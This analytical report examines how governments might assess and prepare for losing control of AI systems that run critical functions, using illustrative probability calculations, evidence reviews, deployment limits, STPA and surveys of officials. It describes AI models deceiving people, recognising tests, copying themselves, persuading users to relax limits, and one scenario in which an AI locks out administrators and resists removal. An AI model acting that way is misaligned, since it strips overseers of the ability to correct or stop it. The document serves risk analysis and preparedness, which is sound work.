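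The UK Government guide says that planners prepare for consequences many risks share, regardless of cause. This makes sense because a hospital needs a generator whatever caused the blackout. The approach works less well if the cause is still active. Engineers restoring power after a storm don't have to regain control of the grid first, but they might if an AI system were still running it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

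Officials would need to estimate the likelihood of loss of control to place it on the register's grid. Suppose they consider one government, one critical function and the next five years, and divide the route to catastrophe into five steps. They then estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
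|---|---|---|
| The government wants an AI system in the role | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The developer objects | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The objection fails | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The system fails in a way that nobody can promptly correct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The harm is catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **All five** | **0.001, or 0.1%** | **0.019, or about 1.9%** |

An objection fails here if the government overrides it or fills the role with another company's model.

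Each high estimate is at most three times its low counterpart, but multiplying the estimates together makes the high result 19 times the low one. The low result would fall in the bottom band of the British register and the high one in the middle band. Carlsmith also multiplied the probabilities of his premises to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, and he roughly doubled his estimate in about a year.

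The last two steps account for most of the gap. Together they multiply the result by six, while the three political steps multiply it by 3.2. An official who wanted a better estimate would benefit from first finding out how the system fails.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, because the steps share causes. A war, for example, would make a government more eager to use AI and less willing to listen to objections. It would also leave less time for testing and put the system where mistakes kill more people. Bengio and colleagues note that the pressures that lead organisations to deploy AI in sensitive settings can also lead them to spend less on safeguards.

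Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of five quiet years, in which the low estimates apply, and a 20 per cent chance of a crisis, in which the high ones do. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.9%, or about 0.46 per cent. An official who averaged each step's probability across the two situations, and then multiplied the averages as if the steps were independent, would get about 0.22 per cent, less than half the correct figure.

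One step can also affect another directly. If a developer objects because its model misidentifies targets, the objection is evidence that the model will fail, so the fourth figure should go up. It should go up further if the government avoids the objection by switching to a weaker model. It might go down if the dispute leads the agency to test the system more thoroughly and restrict what it can do.

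The calculation leaves out roles that the developer accepts. In the low estimate, there is a 50 per cent chance that the government wants the role filled, and the developer doesn't object in 60 per cent of those cases. The chance of an accepted role is therefore 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a role filled over an objection. If accepted systems failed as often as those deployed over an objection, and did as much harm, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the risk, three times as much as the overridden objections. In the high estimate they would add 2.4 percentage points.

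AI systems in roles their developers accept probably suit their jobs better than those in roles developers object to. But in the low estimate, the two groups would pose equal risk if the accepted systems failed a third as often. A government that worried only about the roles developers object to could miss most of the risk.

### What the evidence on AI models supports

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control. Two of them, capabilities and propensity, concern the model itself. The capabilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests and copying itself to other computers.

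A harmful propensity can come from training, even if nobody intended it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

They concluded in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not cause loss of control. They also said it was hard to judge how dangerous a model would have to be to justify mandatory precautions, partly because capabilities may combine in poorly understood ways.

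Later that year, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how good the evidence is. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them judged each study separately on three questions, and the majority decided:

- Did the study really measure the property it claimed to measure?
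- Did it cover all the important parts of that property?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each answer was rated "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found against it. Any other combination made it "weakly" plausible or implausible.

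The reviewers rated six of the eight properties as weakly plausible, including strategic deception, which had the most evidence, with seven assessments. They called self-replication speculative because the two studies of it contradicted each other. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible".

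This grade rates the evidence and isn't a probability, so an official can't use it in the fourth step of the calculation. Uuk and colleagues also had no tested model of how the eight properties combine. They ask policymakers to treat their results as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", because dangerous behaviour may first appear in models more capable than any in the studies. Their search ended in August 2025, and the models in those studies were a generation old by the time the review appeared. Researchers also can't responsibly let a model try to escape onto the real internet, so some of the most worrying abilities may never be tested realistically.

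The reviewers' modest verdict is more credible because three of the six work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The reviewers also say that their selection probably favoured studies with striking positive results.

The rating for situational awareness needs the most careful reading. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests. The reviewers asked the harder question of whether models have real knowledge of themselves or merely recognise familiar questions from their training data. This distinction matters little to an official who relies on tests, because a model that recognises a test for either reason may behave differently during it. Situational awareness was also the only property whose rating changed from implausible to plausible when the reviewers scored more generously. Under the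 strictest scoring, only deception stayed weakly plausible.

The review leaves out control that people delegate or gradually stop exercising. It therefore has no bearing on the ambulance service.

### Limits on where a system works and what it may do

Once governments have bought a model, they have little influence over its capabilities and propensities, but they decide how to deploy it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, base their advice on this.

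They begin by dividing the risk into degrees. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then drew two boundaries:

- A *deviation* does less than about $1.4 billion of damage and is easy to contain. The figure comes from a 2011 US government threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. The deleted database belongs here.
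- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios were of this kind.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios were here, and all of them ended in extinction.

These degrees could help with a risk register. Officials could write a reasonable worst case for a bounded event, such as a week-long grid failure, without first agreeing on whether extinction is plausible. But the measurements behind the degrees are rough. Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but they use the same economic estimate for both, so their graph has only one real dimension. The scenarios are also ones that writers have imagined, which may not be the likely ones, and the playbook gives no probabilities.

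Their practical advice is to limit three things. In the ambulance example, the ministry would first assess the deployment context, including how much is at stake and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. If the danger was too great, it would not deploy the system. Then it would limit what the system can reach. A dispatcher needs emergency calls, maps and a radio link, but not the hospitals' power controls. Finally, it would limit which actions the system may take. The system might be free to send the nearest ambulance but need a person's approval to divert one already on its way to a patient.

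An agency can set such limits on its own network without the developer's help and without knowing whether the model is deceptive, so a government that has just overruled the developer can still use them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade users to relax the limits.

In a control role, however, the agency can't withhold the most dangerous permission. A missile defense system, for example, must be able to fire. The Army can restrict where, when and at what it fires, but if the remaining risk is too high, its only other option is not to deploy the system.

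Stix and colleagues also argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because AI systems will gain more access and even a well-aligned system can malfunction. This could be true even if the risk in any one year was small. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent after 69 years. The claim therefore gives a minister little guidance on how much to spend now.

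### Analysing the whole control system

Barrett and colleagues recommend analyzing AI hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in safety-critical industries have used for years. They argue that traditional hazard analysis, which looks for parts that might break, misses many of the dangers of AI because a system can do harm while every part works as its designers intended. Under STPA, a system is safe as long as whoever or whatever controls it keeps it within certain limits.

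The second Patriot shooting of 2003, in which an order to ready the launchers made a battery in automatic mode fire on a false track, shows how the method works. An STPA analyst working before the war might have gone through these steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. One loss is the death of a friendly pilot. One hazard is a battery that can fire on a track nobody has checked.
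2. Draw the control structure. Headquarters gives orders to the batteries, each battery's computer controls its launchers, and information about tracks and settings should flow back up.
3. Take each order and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to end it too soon. "Bring the launchers to ready" is dangerous when the battery is in automatic mode.
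4. Ask how that could happen. The officer might not know which mode the battery is in, or might have forgotten.

The analyst could then have recommended that the system reject the order until someone switched off automatic mode. She could have found the problem without an accident or a known failure rate.

STPA can also cover cases where people willingly hand over control, which the official definitions largely miss. Barrett and colleagues consider how a control system can degrade gradually. In the ambulance service, an analyst could treat the staff's fading skills as weakening the ministry's ability to correct the machine.

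The method produces a list of ways to lose control without estimating their likelihoods, so officials can't place the result on a risk register's grid. Barrett and colleagues developed their version for one simple arrangement. It doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents or systems that modify themselves, and they don't know whether it would apply to AI far more capable than today's. They don't address how to align a model or whether to deploy it.

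STPA is also harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the analyst must work out what a controller believes about the situation and how that belief could be wrong. She can interview an officer, but a language model's stated reasoning may not match what it then does, as Payne found in his simulated nuclear crises.

### Planning for an emergency

A government can prepare for loss of control without agreeing on how likely it is, just as a school holds fire drills without calculating the chance of a fire. Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, took this approach in a 2025 report on emergency preparedness. According to Stix and colleagues, the report defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition suits emergency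 planning because responders can often see that oversight has failed long before anyone knows why the AI behaved as it did.

Stix and colleagues also describe a scenario by two other RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A useful plan would establish in advance who can order a shutdown, whether engineers can carry it out without going through the AI, and how hospitals will work during it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the plan would also need the developer's help, which could be awkward if the government had overruled the company or was fighting it in court.

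Shutting down an AI that runs a critical function can itself do harm. An air defence battery that is switched off can't stop a missile, and an ambulance service without a dispatcher can't send help. The agency therefore needs people who can take over and who practise regularly. An agency that automated because it was short of staff won't have these people unless it pays to keep them, and it should subtract this cost from the expected savings when deciding whether to automate.

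In February 2026, the British government was asked in another parliamentary question what mechanisms it had to coordinate preparedness for loss of control across departments. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a technology minister, described research by the government's AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He didn't name a mechanism for coordinating departments. The research could make an emergency less likely, but a power grid operator would still need to know whom to call during one. The government may have plans that Narayan didn't mention.

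## What do officials say they believe about these risks?

Researchers have surveyed American local officials, state legislators and military officers about AI, but the questions they report are about particular uses, regulation and trust, not loss of control. The evidence of officials' views on that risk comes mostly from speeches, interviews and bills, which are less reliable guides to what someone believes than an anonymous answer to a precise question.

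### Elected officials

For *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 US local officials in October 2020 through CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials for researchers. They asked how supportive the officials were of nine uses of AI, on a scale from "very unsupportive" to "very supportive", and weighted the answers to represent local officials across the country. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 38 percentage points for surveillance of military targets and by 18 for responding to 911 calls. Opponents were ahead by 12 points for the use of military force and by 32 for decisions about prison sentences.

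Emergency response and military force are both critical functions, but the questions didn't specify whether a person would approve each decision. An official who supported AI for 911 calls might have imagined giving it control, such as letting it decide where to send the only free ambulance, or just having it write down the caller's address.

Some officials brought up control unprompted when Horowitz and Kahn asked them to explain their views on self-driving cars. People who reported no experience with AI made up 40 per cent of respondents but gave 60 per cent of the answers about control. Officials who used AI more were also more likely to support it in most areas. Experience may have relieved them of a needless fear, or people who already liked AI may have been more likely to use it.

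In December 2021 Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could reach, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. Legislators chose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks won't be too hard to address. The second was that those risks are "a major concern" and that innovators should take them more seriously. Seventy-three per cent chose the second, with little difference between Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (70 per cent).

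A random sample of 129 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But about 98 per cent of those contacted didn't reply, and legislators who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. The question also had no option for legislators who thought the risks were serious but that falling behind a rival would be worse. Most respondents probably thought of bias or privacy when they read "social and ethical risks". Of the same legislators, 96 per cent supported the careful management of AI, but that result is hard to interpret because hardly anyone would oppose it.

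*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys from spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents, and got 524 complete responses in the first survey and 504 in the second. Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans.

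The officials' expectations of harm did not change significantly in that time, so support for regulation can rise without a measurable change in what officials expect AI to do. They may have come to think that politicians need a position on AI. But the two samples were different people, and each person saw only some of the questions about AI's effects, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in expectations.

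Of the questions with reported results, the closest to one about catastrophe was about war between great powers. Across both years, 56 per cent of officials expected AI to make such a war more likely, and 24 per cent said they didn't know. This concern is about what countries will do with AI, so an official could hold it and still believe that every system will obey its operators. Fifty-four per cent of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

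### Military officers

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has asked officers more directly about autonomy. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality responses. He used a convenience sample of officers he could reach and doesn't claim that it represents the military.

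Lushenko asked each officer to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". Each officer then rated how much she would trust nine versions of the technology, from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust". Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how many civilians died and whether a human kept some control, so that he could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

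*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the full results and declares no funding. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology under some human control. Trust was lower still when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

On Lushenko's scale, where 0.5 is neutral, these officers on average slightly trusted even fully autonomous technology, though he interprets the result as scepticism about AI. Moving from the lowest to the highest number of civilian deaths reduced their trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. The officers seem to have judged AI mainly by its results, as they might judge artillery. That approach is poorly suited to judging the risk of losing control, because a system can have a good record before people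 lose the ability to stop it.

The officers trusted the technology about equally whether the other country using it was an ally or an adversary such as China. They may still have cared about competition, since an officer may want a weapon she considers unreliable because the enemy has one. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve AI technologies they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer's approval is therefore poor evidence that she thinks the system is safe.

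The 2026 paper is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But Lushenko's question described a technology that an army adopts during a war. He argues that officers use similar criteria at every level, citing Miron and colleagues' (2025) research on senior British officers. That is plausible, but an officer who trusts a drone to find a tank might not trust a model to advise the president on nuclear retaliation.

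Younger soldiers may be more trusting. In November 2023 Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 cadets in university officer training programmes across the United States. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission.

Officials answered the questions in these papers between 2020 and 2023, although the papers came out between 2021 and 2026. The war college students replied seven months after GPT-4 was released. The automation bias test at West Point in May 2025 is more recent, but it measured how cadets responded to advice, not what they thought about losing control of AI.

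The surveys also didn't sample any defence secretaries, their senior advisers or energy ministers, who would decide whether to put an AI in a control role. Nor do the researchers report asking anyone whether a government should overrule a developer that considers its model unfit. Polls of the public can't substitute for asking officials. In February 2025, *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did, so voters' answers would have been a bad guide to ministers' views.

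### Four positions in public

Officials' public statements fall roughly into four positions. Some officials have taken more than one of them.

The first view is that the risk is speculative. People often cite US vice-president JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 as an example, but Vance was setting priorities and didn't claim that catastrophe was impossible or even unlikely. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also said that safety concerns should not all go out the window.

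David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, came closer to that claim. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that competing companies' models were performing at similar levels, rather than one leading model improving itself and leaving the others behind, as had been predicted. This is a reasonable argument against one route to catastrophe. It has little bearing on the risk that a government gives an ordinary model control of a critical function and then can't take it back, because that could happen even with a dozen equally good models on the market.

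The British government has been less dismissive. According to *Superintelligent AI* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record, the House of Lords heard on 26 January that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. Eight days later, the government whip Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He said this would significantly affect the economy and national security. A government can hold both views, because an uncertain risk can still be large enough to prepare for.

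A second group of officials accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks falling behind is more dangerous. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too risky. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 also ranks falling behind as the greater danger.

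This position requires some estimate of two risks, losing a war to a better-armed rival and losing control of an AI system, but Vance didn't give a probability for either. If losing the war is much more likely, a country could rationally accept a good deal of danger from its own AI. But the comparison changes if rushing makes both sides' systems less reliable, because a country that wins the race could still lose control of what it has built.

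President Trump took a third position in September 2026. According to Axios, he rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In his view, a president can manage AI by ordinary command. A serious argument for this view is that Americans elect a president to make dangerous decisions, and he already commands nuclear weapons and an army that could overthrow him. Someone who trusts him with those could reasonably ask why AI needs a separate authority.

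The argument holds only if the machine obeys, which is in doubt in a loss of control. A president can't order a shutdown if nobody has told him about the problem, or if his staff have no way to carry out the order. Even when the chain of command works, an order to a machine can have effects that the person giving it didn't foresee, which is why a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems to be controllable, so his administration's policy doesn't rely on a strong president alone.

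Officials in the fourth group want binding limits. Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, developers who released a covered system without taking part in the Department of Energy's evaluations would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 the British Labour peer Baroness Berger said AI companies were "racing towards superintelligence, despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat to humanity". The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that the campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill, and that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

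*Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary, want binding rules on the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian promoting a bill on superintelligence, writing in PoliticsHome (2026), puts such a coalition at over 125. Westminster's two chambers alone have well over 1,300 members, so fewer than one in ten have joined. The others may disagree, may not have thought about it, or may agree but avoid signing campaign statements.

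In these examples, the people who play down or accept the risk work in the executive branch, while those calling for limits are legislators or former ministers. That could be because running a government teaches people what is practical. But a serving minister who called for limits would also be criticising their own government, whereas a backbencher risks much less.

### Why statements are weak evidence of belief

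Officials often speak for an institution. Lord Leong answered for the government as one of its whips, so his words are good evidence of its official line but little evidence of his own opinion. Hegseth likewise used his memorandum to instruct a department, and a leader who wants staff to move faster has a reason to play down doubts even if he shares them.

Politicians also use the word "risk" for very different things. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added, and called that his own biggest nightmare. Someone who counted him then among the senators worried about AI would have been right, but could have mistaken which risk worried him most. Two years later he was sponsoring a bill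 on loss of control.

When an official says different things at different times, it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind or adapted to his audience. Vance sounded much more concerned when he spoke to Douthat in May 2025 than he had in Paris in February. He may have changed his mind, since he told Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April in which AI escapes human control. But the setting may also explain the difference. In Paris he was addressing governments whose regulations he wanted to discourage, while with Douthat he was having a long conversation about religion and technology.

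An official's public statement is evidence of what he believes only if officials with different beliefs would tend to say different things. As an invented example, suppose half of all defence ministers privately worry about loss of control, and 90 per cent of the worried ones and 95 per cent of the others say publicly that humans will always be in charge. A minister who says this is about 51 per cent likely to be unworried, barely more than the 50 per cent assumed at the start. If the remaining ministers all voice concern, one who does so is about 67 per cent likely to be worried. A defence minister who publicly doubted his own programme would therefore tell us much more about his beliefs than one who defended it.

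Officials' actions are usually better evidence of their beliefs than their words, but here their actions are also ambiguous. A minister might put an AI in charge of a power grid because he thinks the danger is negligible, or because he thinks it is serious but worth accepting. To distinguish the two, researchers could anonymously ask officials how likely it is that operators would be unable to promptly stop an AI in one specific role at some point in the next five years, and what likelihood they would accept in return for the benefits. An official who answered 0.1 per cent and then 1 per cent would be discounting the risk, at least by the standards of most experts who worry about it. One who answered 5 per cent and then 10 per cent would be knowingly accepting it.

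## Why do officials discount or accept the risk?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senior leaders in a memorandum on AI strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Officials seldom state the trade-off so plainly. Much of the evidence about their reasons therefore comes from how governments have handled other rare dangers, such as floods, shuttle launches and nuclear alerts.

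### An order to hurry

Hegseth named seven priority projects, ranging from a chatbot platform for the department's three million staff to AI agents that would help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's AI office must report every month on how fast these projects deploy and rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to add the "any lawful use" clause to the department's contracts for AI services. The department later broke with Anthropic over this clause.

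A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring rules. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, though Hegseth didn't mention the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was given the job of setting up the board. He is also one of the officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon before development starts.

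In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, complain that the department will measure success by how quickly it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. This is partly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and wanted feedback from operators within days, which would expose some faults. But the unclassified text doesn't include a request to count errors or the times a system failed to stop when ordered.

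He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. The earlier test of the drones that hunt armoured vehicles involved 3,000 encounters. To repeat it for each new model in that time, the Army would have to run 100 trials a day, which is possible with recorded footage but hardly on a test range. Suppliers will also be under pressure to update quickly. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight predicts that the department may choose companies partly for how often they update their models.

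Hegseth was comparing two expected losses, each the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Hurrying is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from defeat in a war by more than it increases the expected loss from a serious AI failure. He gave no figures, but suppose for illustration that the two events would be equally bad and that skipping a year of tests makes a serious failure one percentage point more likely. If China will deploy as fast as it can whatever America does, skipping the tests might make defeat two points less likely, and Hegseth would be right. But if China is hurrying mostly because America is, it will skip its own tests too, and the advantage might shrink to half a point, which would make him wrong.

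Hegseth's argument holds only if rivals won't slow down when America does and if their hurried systems work, since an enemy gains little from weapons that misfire. He may have intelligence that supports both assumptions, but in the public text he simply called military AI a race.

Hegseth also set no limit on how imperfect the alignment could be. Nobody can build a perfectly aligned system, so a department that insisted on one would never deploy anything. But his sentence covers a system that sometimes keeps firing after an order to stop as well as one that sometimes formats a report wrongly.

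### Rivals and war

Officials who want to hurry usually cite competition. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the department launched the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The same pressure led Ukraine to adopt guidance software for its drones, even though nobody can call off a drone once jamming has cut its link.

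Smaller wars could also lead other governments to accept the risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine wars in which at least one side isn't a great power, including civil wars and proxy wars. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A government in such a war may deploy an AI system before it is reliable, because the government loses lives or territory with each month of delay. If the war drags on and the government runs short of capable officials, it may give the system their work, along with access to secrets and the power to issue orders. A failure would then be harder to deal with, because inspectors might not be able to see what was happening in a war zone, tell whether an AI had caused it, or safely reach the machines to shut them down.

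Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and don't quantify it. It applies only once the countries and armed groups in these wars have AI capable enough to be dangerous. They also explain how war could have the opposite effect. A commander may prefer an old weapon she understands to a new one that might fail in battle, and AI could strengthen a weak government's supervision by keeping better records. Hegseth's wording slightly supports their main hypothesis. He told staff to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war", which suggests he thought that people at war accept more risk.

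Competition doesn't explain the Pentagon's treatment of Claude well, though, because officials whose main fear was falling behind would have kept a model that was hard to replace. The Soviet designers of Perimeter left the launch to officers in a bunker despite facing a very threatening rival. The Australian and Dutch benefits agencies had no foreign rival when they handed decisions to software.

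### What voters notice

Politicians may neglect rare disasters because voters don't reward them for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning.

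From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37. Counting all later years, and allowing for interest and wear on flood defences, each dollar saved about $15. Relief spending didn't reduce future damage, but it won the president's party one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent.

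Voters ignored even preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term, so politicians leaving office before the benefits arrive can't fully explain why officials discount risks. The size of a project made no difference either. Voters did respond to relief that the government paid directly to individuals, but not to relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, because tests, spare staff and shutdown drills protect everyone without giving individuals any money.

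*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that officials have misjudged voters. In its national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Survey respondents can exaggerate their foresight, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did.

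State legislators seem to have made this mistake. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of the same research.

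A lack of information may explain why people who want prevention don't vote for it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports a study finding that people who oppose preparedness spending tend to lack information about its advantages rather than experience of disasters. Gilens and colleagues note that the median respondent in that study gave 48 per cent of an imaginary $100 million to preparedness, so there was less opposition to explain than the researchers supposed. Voters may well want prevention but never learn who paid for it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials to explain to voters that the spending will prevent personal losses and suffering.

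Officials have a harder time showing voters that they prevented harm from military AI than from floods. A mayor can point to a flood wall, but a defence minister who decides not to field a weapon has little to show voters, and the test results that persuaded her may be secret.

Electoral incentives help explain why Congress hasn't pressed the Pentagon harder. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Republican leaders largely went along with the president's expansion of power over defence because members fear their own voters and the primary challengers he might support. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have less to fear from him. Electoral incentives explain the Pentagon's own choices poorly. Its appointees don't stand for election, and voters have for decades tolerated a department that spends most of its money on preventing or preparing for wars that mostly don't happen.

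### Who gets the blame

An official who delays a useful system will probably face complaints within weeks. If she approves a dangerous one, it may work well for years, and she may have moved to another job before it fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she expects to stay for two years, the system has a 0.5 per cent chance of a disastrous failure each year, and such a failure would do her career 100 points of harm. Approving the system then does her career about one point of harm on average. If delaying it would certainly do five points of harm, she will approve it, even if the disaster would kill thousands of people. She doesn't have to think the risk is small or worth taking for the country, because most of it falls on other people.

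Hegseth's memorandum makes delay easy to see and is more lenient about failure, which it says "accelerates learning and improvement". Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify themselves to Michael within seven days, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink passes the message down in his department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, where he expects every leader to "dismantle barriers" and calls success "not optional".

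Leniency about failure makes sense for many software projects, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. But the official who approves a weapon usually isn't the one blamed when it fails. After a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer on duty, but not for the people who had kept the automatic mode for two decades.

The memorandum shows what managers have to report but not what happens to their careers, so support for this explanation is indirect. The risk of blame can also encourage delay. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Drug regulators have had a reputation for being too slow ever since, partly because the victims of a bad drug are easier to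 identify than the patients who would have benefited from a delayed one. In war, delay often attracts more blame, because the soldiers who die waiting for a better weapon have families who vote, while the people an AI wrongly attacks are usually foreigners.

### Getting used to warnings

People can also stop seeing a danger because they have lived with it. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the original design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the problem and decided the safety margin was large enough to keep flying. More erosion followed, some of it worse, but the shuttles kept coming back, and engineers came to see the damage as an ordinary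 feature of the design.

On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's boosters advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because cold stiffened the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

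Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed the joint was acceptable, so they were discounting the risk to the crew rather than knowingly accepting it. An official who concluded from a few good years that an AI system was safe would also be discounting the risk.

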